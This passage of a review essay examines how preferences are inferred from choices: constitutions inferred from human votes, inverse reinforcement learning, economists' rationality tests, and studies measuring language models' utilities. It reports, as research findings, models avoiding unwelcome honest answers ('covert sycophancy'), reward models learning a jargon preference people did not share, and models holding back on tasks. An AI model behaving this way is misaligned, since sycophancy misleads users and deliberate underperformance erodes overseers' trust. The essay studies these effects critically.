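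A principle can't fully explain a vote if its meaning depends on who reads it. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed 72% of the time on which answer it favored. When a single model applied the same principles twice, it agreed with itself 81% of the time. So about 19 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement between models would probably have occurred with one model. Many principles are apparently too vague for even one model to apply consistently, and differences between models add to the problem.

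### How good is 65%?

A judge model's accuracy with written principles should be compared with its accuracy without them, not just with the 50% expected from guessing, because the model already favors some kinds of answers. Findeis and colleagues tested GPT-4o on AlpacaEval both ways, and it predicted 68% of votes with the principles and 73% without them. Clifford and colleagues report 65% with principles but give no result without them, so their figure could come largely from the judges' existing preferences.

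The majority rule is better evidence because it doesn't require a model to judge which answer is better overall. A model still applies each principle, though, and applying "provides accurate and complete information" is close to making that overall judgment.

We also don't know how far 65% is below the maximum. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people asked to rate routine exchanges such as greetings may give a rating without having a preference. No principle could explain such votes, so even an accurate constitution would fail to predict some votes.

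Principles need to be tested on new votes because they do better on the votes used to choose them. Clifford and colleagues added principles one at a time, choosing whichever most improved the majority rule on the training pairs. The rule got 69.5% of those votes right, almost nine points more than on new ones. With DeepSeek on AlpacaEval, the median principle applied to about 2 of the 520 training pairs, and median accuracy on the training pairs was 100%. On new pairs, the same principles were right 59% of the time on average.

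### What refinement improved

Clifford and colleagues' refinement, ICAI+, discards weak candidates early. It then shows the discoverer cases where a mediocre principle succeeded and failed, and prompts it for a better version. In the table, the majority rule gained about four points and nearly matched the judge. This gain is useful because anyone can check how a majority rule reached its prediction. The share of pairs that both executors got right rose from 49% to 54%, but the share that both got wrong stayed at 24%.

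Models still disagreed about what the principles meant, and they agreed slightly less often on whether a principle applied. The researchers attribute this drop largely to the weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, which may have struggled with the more complex wording.

Rewriting can also make a principle harder to refute. One refined principle favors accurate, complete answers, "avoiding both unnecessary wordiness and insufficient detail". An annotator could use it to justify a vote for either the longer or the shorter answer. Other principles gained exceptions that begin with "unless". Such an exception may be correct, for instance for simple questions, but it also lets the principle fit votes that would have counted against it. Still, the gain on new votes suggests that refinement did more than make the principles harder to refute.

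Different constitutions can also predict votes about equally well. On PRISM, before refinement, DeepSeek's constitution predicted 65.7% of the 400 test votes and GPT-4o-mini's predicted 66.0%, a difference of about one vote. DeepSeek's principles favored answers that showed understanding of the user's concern or focused on relationships, while GPT-4o-mini's favored answers that invited the user to say more or gave advice on managing cash flow.

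Clifford and colleagues picked these two constitutions because their accuracies matched, so the example shows that equally accurate rivals exist but not how common they are. The match may also be partly due to the use of different judges. Under the majority rule, DeepSeek's principles predicted 65.2% of votes and GPT-4o-mini's predicted 60.8%. Giving both constitutions to the same judge would have been a fairer comparison.

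### Finding features before looking at votes

A discoverer that sees the votes can tailor its principles to them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, avoid this by describing the answers first. They train a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired answers, which gives 32 features per dataset, such as the use of emojis. A language model names each feature, and the researchers keep the name only if it predicts where the feature appears in other pairs. Only then do they test whether the feature goes with winning:

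P(answer A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ converts the total into a probability. If answers with many headings won only because they were longer, γ would account for their success and β would be close to zero. Separating the two effects requires some answers that have more headings without being longer.

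The researchers also estimated how predictable the votes were by training a neural network on them without requiring it to be understandable. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this network scored 0.716 on Chatbot Arena and the features scored 0.700. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of votes on helpfulness and harmlessness, the network scored 0.789 and the features scored 0.587, so the features missed most of what was predictable.

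Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, taking each method's top ten features or principles per dataset. After they controlled for length, 43 of their 50 features significantly predicted votes, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI.

A language model also compared the features with the reasons people had written for their votes. At least one of the four features active in a pair matched the stated reason 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. This shows that the features are often about things people notice. But a match required only the same topic, so a feature counted even if the person's reason expressed the opposite preference.

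A feature of an answer can strongly predict votes and still be explained wrongly. In one dataset, emphasizing environmental sustainability was associated with a 34-percentage-point lower chance of winning. Reading the examples suggested that the topic was often irrelevant. For example, someone who wanted an outfit for a formal event got a recommendation to rent or buy secondhand. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely reason, since 75% of the voters described themselves as center or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not cause the votes. Collecting votes on prompts where sustainability is relevant would test whether irrelevance explains the result.

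### Controls for inferred principles

Researchers could shuffle the votes, like the labels in the shop's refund log, by randomly swapping winners and losers in the training pairs. If a judge using a constitution inferred from those pairs still predicted about 65% of real votes on new pairs, little of that accuracy would come from the principles. The votes on the new pairs must stay unshuffled, because a judge using any constitution would predict only about 50% of shuffled votes.

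Neither Findeis's group nor Clifford's reports this test, but Findeis and colleagues did reverse every vote in AlpacaEval, and the discoverer wrote principles for these votes even though nobody had cast them. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed votes without a constitution and 66% with one inferred from them, so the principles clearly influenced it. However, reversing GPT-4o's own choices would have matched 72%. The constitution may therefore have amounted to little more than an instruction to choose the worse answer.

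Findeis and colleagues also swapped constitutions between two groups of PRISM participants. The first group's constitution reproduced 77% of that group's votes, and the other group's constitution reproduced 50% of those votes. But the 77% was measured on the same 30 votes the discoverer had read, so overfitting may explain some of the difference.

A length-only rule is even easier to run because it only counts words. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that in MultiPref, another dataset of votes, one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other in 58.7% of judgments, and the longer answer won 73% of those. Choosing the longer answer in these cases and guessing at random in the rest would be right about 63.5% of the time (0.587 × 0.73 + 0.413 × 0.5). A constitution that scored 65% on MultiPref would beat this rule by only about 1.5 percentage points.

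Length matters less in the datasets that Clifford and colleagues used. When Findeis and colleagues had a language model choose the "overly lengthy" answer, it was right 57% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 58% on PRISM. With the original principles, Clifford and colleagues' judges averaged 60% on Chatbot Arena and 68% on PRISM. The two groups used different samples, and a word count might do better than a model's judgment of which answer is too long, but length alone probably does not explain the PRISM result.

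Length still has some influence on response ratings in PRISM. Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity in a survey. The survey did not include length, but Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that length was at least as strongly linked to response ratings as text-based measures of the surveyed qualities. Participants' stated priorities did not predict how much they rewarded length, but their written requests for shorter or longer answers did. A constitution that lists only admirable qualities may therefore sound right to the voters and still omit something that affects their votes.

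The most informative control is to collect votes on new pairs that differ in one property. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to add more of one property, then rewrote the result to remove it again. Each pair consisted of these two rewrites, so both answers had been through the model. Three people voted on each of 100 pairs per property.

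On average, people were slightly less likely to prefer the answer with more of the tested property (a correlation of −0.12). Reward models, which developers train on votes to score answers, were more likely to prefer it (+0.36). People and reward models largely agreed about lists, though. The length test added words without adding information, so it doesn't show whether people like long answers that use the space well.

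Neither Findeis's group nor Clifford's tested its principles on pairs like these. An easier option is to look for existing votes where the rival explanations predict different winners. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. A rule that favors longer answers gets every one of these pairs wrong by design, so a fair test would include all the pairs in which the longer answer was less thorough, whichever answer won.

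Findeis and colleagues argue that a harmful principle that fits the votes is worth knowing about even if no voter followed it, because a model trained on the votes may learn it. The jargon results support this argument. In a sample of the votes used to train the reward models, answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time. On the new pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority about jargon more than half the time. They had apparently learned a preference for jargon that most people did not share.

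## Utilities and rewards inferred from choices

Economists and AI researchers often explain choices with numbers rather than a list of written principles. They assign each outcome a utility, or reward, so that what a person chose gets a higher number than what the person turned down. Many different sets of numbers fit the same choices, and some of them describe opposite desires, so numbers are not necessarily more objective than written reasons.

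### From behavior to reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is obvious for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw) but not for scrambling an egg. To address this, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from someone's behavior and looks for a reward that would make that behavior the best available. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is its largest published use. Google Maps inferred from 110 million trips how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and the recommended routes improved by 16% to 24%.

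A simpler program could copy what people do, but an inferred reward can also predict what they would do in new conditions. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that it is hard to predict the effects of a lower tax from past data. Economists estimated what Danish drivers want from a car, then simulated their choices under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on gas could leave most people better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. The accuracy of such a forecast depends on how well the preferences were estimated.

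Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and they already saw its main difficulty. A large set of rewards makes the same behavior optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. Even a reward of zero for everything fits. If nothing matters to a driver, every route is equally good, so whichever one the driver took was optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by the widest margin. They also preferred rewards that are zero in most situations, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. These rules select a single reward but provide no evidence that it is the right one.

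Better data solves part of the problem. Suppose a woman walks to work along a river, past a bakery. She may like the river or the bread, and we can't learn which from another year of the same walks. If the bakery moves to another street, we might learn it from her next walk. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a researcher who can design the surroundings freely needs only a few such experiments. The ambiguity that remains is mostly in the scale and zero point of the rewards. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behavior as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Experiments also can't rule out a reward of zero everywhere, because any behavior is consistent with it.

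Others have found similar results for people who choose with some randomness. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two suitably different environments are typically enough to determine the reward, apart from an added constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition for checking whether the observed people differ enough. All these proofs assume that people are good at getting what they want, or fall short in a known way.

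### Tea, coffee and irrational people

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behavior, including all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behavior and has to infer both the reward and the planner.

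Suppose Ben can have tea or coffee every afternoon, and always has tea. At least three pairs fit:

| Ben is | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards are |

A program built to please Ben should bring him tea in the first case, coffee in the second, and either drink in the third. If the program cannot rule out any reward, its best protection is to pick a drink at random, which halves the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that no strategy can guarantee a larger reduction.

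Watching Ben in new situations does not show whether he is rational or anti-rational. If tea triples in price and he switches to coffee, the inferred rewards have to account for money, but an anti-rational Ben with all those rewards reversed would switch too. The two explanations fit the same choices in every environment, so the experiments that Amin and Singh recommend cannot distinguish them.

Preferring the simplest explanation does little to help us choose between the rational Ben and the anti-rational one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Adding 1 to both of the anti-rational Ben's rewards doesn't change what he wants, and it makes them 0 for tea and 1 for coffee. The two programs then amount to "likes tea, picks the best" and "likes coffee, picks the worst", and neither is noticeably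 shorter.

The indifferent pair is also about as simple as any explanation can be:

1. Any planner and reward that reproduce Ben's behavior can serve as a program for that behavior. The shortest program for the behavior is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair.

2. Adding "and he wants nothing" to a program for the behavior takes only a few more symbols, and gives the indifferent pair.

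3. So the indifferent pair is at most slightly longer than the simplest pair.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol. The result holds for languages that, like ordinary ones, can briefly express steps such as "pick the highest".

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable, with the right mixture of desires and biases, is much more complex than these degenerate ones. They call this a conjecture, and it is the weaker part of their case. They point out that a full account would have to state how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational.

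These are good reasons to think the reasonable explanation is complex. But human behavior is complex too, and the shortest program that generates it might be the one that describes how it really arises. The conjecture's logic would also seem to rule out finding the laws of physics by looking for simple theories, since "whatever happened had to happen" also fits every observation. Even if the true pair is the simplest of all, though, simplicity still isn't a good guide to what Ben wants, because the reversed pair is about as simple.

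### Weak wants and poor planning

The same choices can fit different accounts of what a person values. A smoker who says he wants to quit may value cigarettes above his health, or he may value his health more and give in to cravings. A program will order his cigarettes if it accepts the first explanation, but might hide them if it accepts the second.

A common model in IRL shows how rationality and reward trade off. It assumes that people choose the better option more often, but not always:

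P(tea) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d/σ))

Here d is how much more Ben values tea than coffee, and σ is how random his choices are. If he has tea on 73% of afternoons, d/σ must be 1. He may have a mild preference that he follows fairly closely (d = 1, σ = 1), or a preference ten times as strong that he follows ten times as erratically (d = 10, σ = 10), because his choices determine only the ratio. Researchers usually fix σ by convention, so when they report that Ben likes tea more than Ana does, he may only be more consistent.

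Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People judge what others want and when they lapse all the time, and often agree, so they must share assumptions that did not come from watching behavior. A researcher can adopt such assumptions openly, such as that people mostly do what gets them what they want, which rules out the anti-rational Ben. Asking Ben what he wants also helps, if we assume he doesn't say the opposite of what he means. These assumptions are sensible in the tea example, but in the smoker's case the conclusion depends mostly on them.

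Better information is enough to correct some errors in inferred preferences. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that an inferred preference for staying at home may reflect a lack of usable childcare or transport. Researchers could check whether the same people go out more once they have a babysitter.

### Would random choices pass?

Economists often test whether any set of utilities would fit a person's choices, which is easier than determining which utilities the person has. Passing the test makes a shopper look rational, but a shopper who chose at random might also pass.

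The best-known warning came from the economist Gary Becker in 1962. When the price of something rises, people usually buy less of it, and textbooks derive this from the assumption that people maximize utility. As *Tests of Competing Theories of Consumer Choice and the Representative Consumer Hypothesis* (1987) recounts, Becker showed that the same pattern could also result from essentially random behavior. Suppose shoppers have $12 each and divide it at random between apples and bread. If apples cost $1, each shopper can buy 0 to 12 of them, and the average is 6. If the price rises to $2, each can buy at most 6 and the average falls to 3, so demand halves even though the shoppers have no preferences.

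Tests of individual consistency have the same weakness. Suppose Ana spends $12 a week on apples and bread:

| | Apples | Loaves |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 price | $1 | $2 |
| Week 2 price | $2 | $1 |
| Bought in week 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Bought in week 2 | 5 | 2 |

In each week, the other week's basket would have cost her only $9, and she turned it down. If she always prefers more food to less, no stable preferences fit both choices.

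A shopper who divided her money at random, with every division equally likely, would pass this test 89% of the time. She fails only if her week 1 basket would have cost less than $12 in week 2 and her week 2 basket would have cost less than $12 in week 1. In week 1 she can buy from 0 to 12 apples, and only baskets with fewer than 4 would have cost less in week 2, so she picks one of these a third of the time. In week 2 she is equally likely to pick a basket with fewer than 4 loaves, which would have cost less in week 1. The chance of a violation is therefore ⅓ × ⅓, or 1 in 9.

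Different prices would not make a random shopper fail much more often. If half of each week's baskets were cheaper in the other week, a random shopper would fail ½ × ½, or 25% of the time. Two straight budget lines can come close to that rate but never reach it, because lines that cross at both their midpoints are the same line. So on any two budgets, a random shopper passes more than 75% of the time. If Ana got a raise in week 2 and prices stayed the same, the two lines would not cross, and nobody could fail.

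More data make the test harder to pass by luck. With 20 pairs of weeks like Ana's, each with different goods, a random shopper would pass them all only about 9% of the time. The economist Stephen Bronars proposed reporting this kind of figure in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (1987), which measures a test's power by how often a shopper who picks at random from the budget line fails it. Critics rightly reply that nobody shops that way, so detecting such a shopper is a minimal requirement, but a test that doesn't meet it is useless. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) goes further and makes random behavior the null hypothesis, so that a shopper counts as rational only if the data reject it.

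The economists Drew Fudenberg, Wayne Gao and Annie Liang extended the idea from consistency tests to whole theories. They generate many random data sets, fit the theory to each, and compare its average error with that of a simple baseline. The result is the theory's *restrictiveness*, which ranges from 0 for a theory that fits every data set perfectly to 1 for a theory that never improves on the baseline.

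Suppose a theory of gambling removes 95% of the baseline's error on people's real choices. If it also removes 90% of the error on random data, its restrictiveness is only 0.1, and the good fit is weak evidence about people. If it removes 20% on random data, its restrictiveness is 0.8, and the fit is impressive. Without further assumptions, Armstrong and Mindermann's planners and rewards would have a restrictiveness of 0, because every behavior fits some planner-reward pair.

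### The utilities of language models

These questions became important for AI in 2025, when Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, a group led by the Center for AI Safety, reported in *Utility Engineering* that language models have coherent values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, labeled A and B, and had each model answer with only the letter of the one it would prefer. They usually asked each question ten times, and used both orders of the options.

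They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit the answers as well as possible:

P(model prefers x to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the result into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

The larger the model, the better such utilities predicted its other answers. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems "emerge in LLMs in a meaningful sense", and that some of the values are disturbing. By their calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

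This test is much harder to pass by luck than Ana's. Three comparisons have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a model that answered at random would produce cycles 25% of the time. The result rules out random answers from the largest models.

Consistent choices do not rule out other dull explanations. A program that always picks the alphabetically first outcome never produces a cycle, and utilities based on spelling would predict its answers perfectly. A more plausible rule is to pick whichever outcome most people would call better. A model trained on a lot of human writing could do this consistently without the ranking affecting its other behavior. The models' utilities also became more similar as the models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overlapping training data.

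Mazeika and colleagues did use random numbers as a control, but to test whether the utilities depended on how the questions were presented. They put the questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in seven languages, with typing errors, with different labels and in the middle of programming tasks. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated, while randomly generated utilities were not. This is good evidence that the wording of the question did not produce the ranking in those two models. The random baseline adds little, since unrelated random numbers would rarely correlate.

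### Answers that depend on the order

The order of the options had more influence. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was A. With $10,000 it always took the money, and with $1,000 it always took the car. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to pick a letter, so they averaged over both orders, which turns "always A" into a 50–50 split. The utilities then fitted much better.

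The car example supports this interpretation, but an ordinary bias toward "A" would produce the same answers if it mattered only in close cases. Averaging removes the effect under either explanation, so the better fit is not evidence for one over the other. Offering a third answer, "no preference", might distinguish them. A model that had been using "A" to express indifference should switch to the new answer, while a biased one might keep answering "A".

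Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, directly tested how the order of options affects choices instead of averaging over different orders. Twelve models chose between investments described only by their expected return and risk. Their choices contained almost no cycles, and they turned down investments that were worse in both respects. But moving an investment within the list could change how much a model valued it.

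In Buchanan and Foster's experiments, adding an option clearly worse than one of two investments could also shift how strongly a model preferred one of the two over the other. Suppose a model picks investment X twice as often as investment Y. Under the standard model of choice they use, that ratio should stay the same when such an option is added. They conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not.

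This is a problem for claims such as that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life, because they depend on the strength of its preferences. To calculate these exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country, in which the utility of saving N lives is a × ln(N) + b, and found the numbers of lives at which two countries' utilities are equal. If a is 0.5 for both countries, raising one country's curve by 0.35 doubles the exchange rate, and 0.35 is a small shift when utilities run from about −3 to 3. The order in which GPT-4o ranks the countries is probably more reliable than the exchange rates.

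### Models that do the tasks they choose

Saying that one would prefer a kayak costs nothing. Economists put more trust in *revealed* preferences, which people show when they have to live with the choice. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they had picked. They ran three experiments:

- **Length.** A model chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. Three kinds of task were tedious, such as converting temperatures, and three were creative, such as inventing metaphors.

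- **Questions.** A model chose which of two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from the website Quora. The researchers worked out the other 20 from what models write when told to write anything they like, and called these "leisure" questions.

- **Jobs.** A model chose between work tasks from nine industries and began the one it preferred. The software cut it off after 300 tokens, which the model did not know in advance.

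Most models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. Nearly every model preferred leisure questions to all other kinds. Models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues call these tendencies tedium aversion, leisure seeking and covert sycophancy.

The choices may be real but mislabeled. All three tedious tasks have checkable answers, and none of the creative ones do. A model that had learned in training to avoid mistakes would also prefer 80 temperature conversions to 160, but would not have that reason to write fewer metaphors. Tedium and the risk of error occur together in these tasks, as rudeness and lateness do in the refund log. Testing tedious tasks without a right answer, or entertaining puzzles with one, would separate the two explanations.

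The leisure result has a similar difficulty. The leisure questions were the only ones in that comparison written with a language model, and Wang and colleagues also found that models prefer well-written questions. Comparing them with equally well-written questions about another topic, such as plumbing, would show how much the topic affects the choices. The researchers acknowledge that features correlated with their labels could explain the choices.

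They randomized the order of the options in every trial and estimated each model's bias toward a position so that they could remove it from the preference scores. Several models had large biases, but the measure of coherence used the raw choices. When the order is random, a model that always picks the first option is in effect choosing at random, so it produces many cycles.

Position bias affects the claim that more capable models are more coherent. On the Quora-style questions, the correlation between capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67 across all 20 models and −0.60 without those that had strong position biases. On the job tasks, the correlation without those models was −0.25, which could easily be chance (p = 0.42). Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include every model, because choices that depend on position are incoherent whatever the reason. That is a fair description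 of the choices, but it does not show whether more capable models have better-ordered preferences between jobs or just less position bias. The main results do not include a comparison with random choice, though it would be easy to add the 25% rate of cycles that coin flips would produce.

### Coherence and wanting

In experiments with people, researchers make choices matter by giving participants what they choose. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the model has to do the task it chooses. This matters to the model only if it already cares which task it does, so the requirement cannot show that it cares. The requirement does show that the choice is more than a statement about a hypothetical option.

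Better evidence that a model wants something would be that the same ranking predicts what the model does when nobody is asking about its preferences. Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence of this kind from open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. But these questions still ask about preferences, and a model that knows which painting is the most famous could give the same answer whether it is choosing between options or answering an open question.

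Another test is whether a model works harder for something it supposedly values. People who want money usually work harder when they are paid for results. According to Wang and colleagues, Zhou and Ackerman tried in 2026 to improve models' performance by offering outcomes the models had said they preferred, and found no reliable effect. The models may already have been doing their best, so no reward could have helped. Repeating the experiment on tasks where models are known to hold back would avoid this problem.

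A model could make incoherent choices and still want something. People's choices also shift with the order of the options, as the stockings study found, and few would say that the shoppers had no preferences. Where a coherent preference came from also matters little. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned one model to have whatever attitude to risk they specified, and its choices closely matched the target. That attitude affects someone who lets a model manage their savings, whether or not the model wants anything, and testing it requires only showing the model new investments in more than one order.
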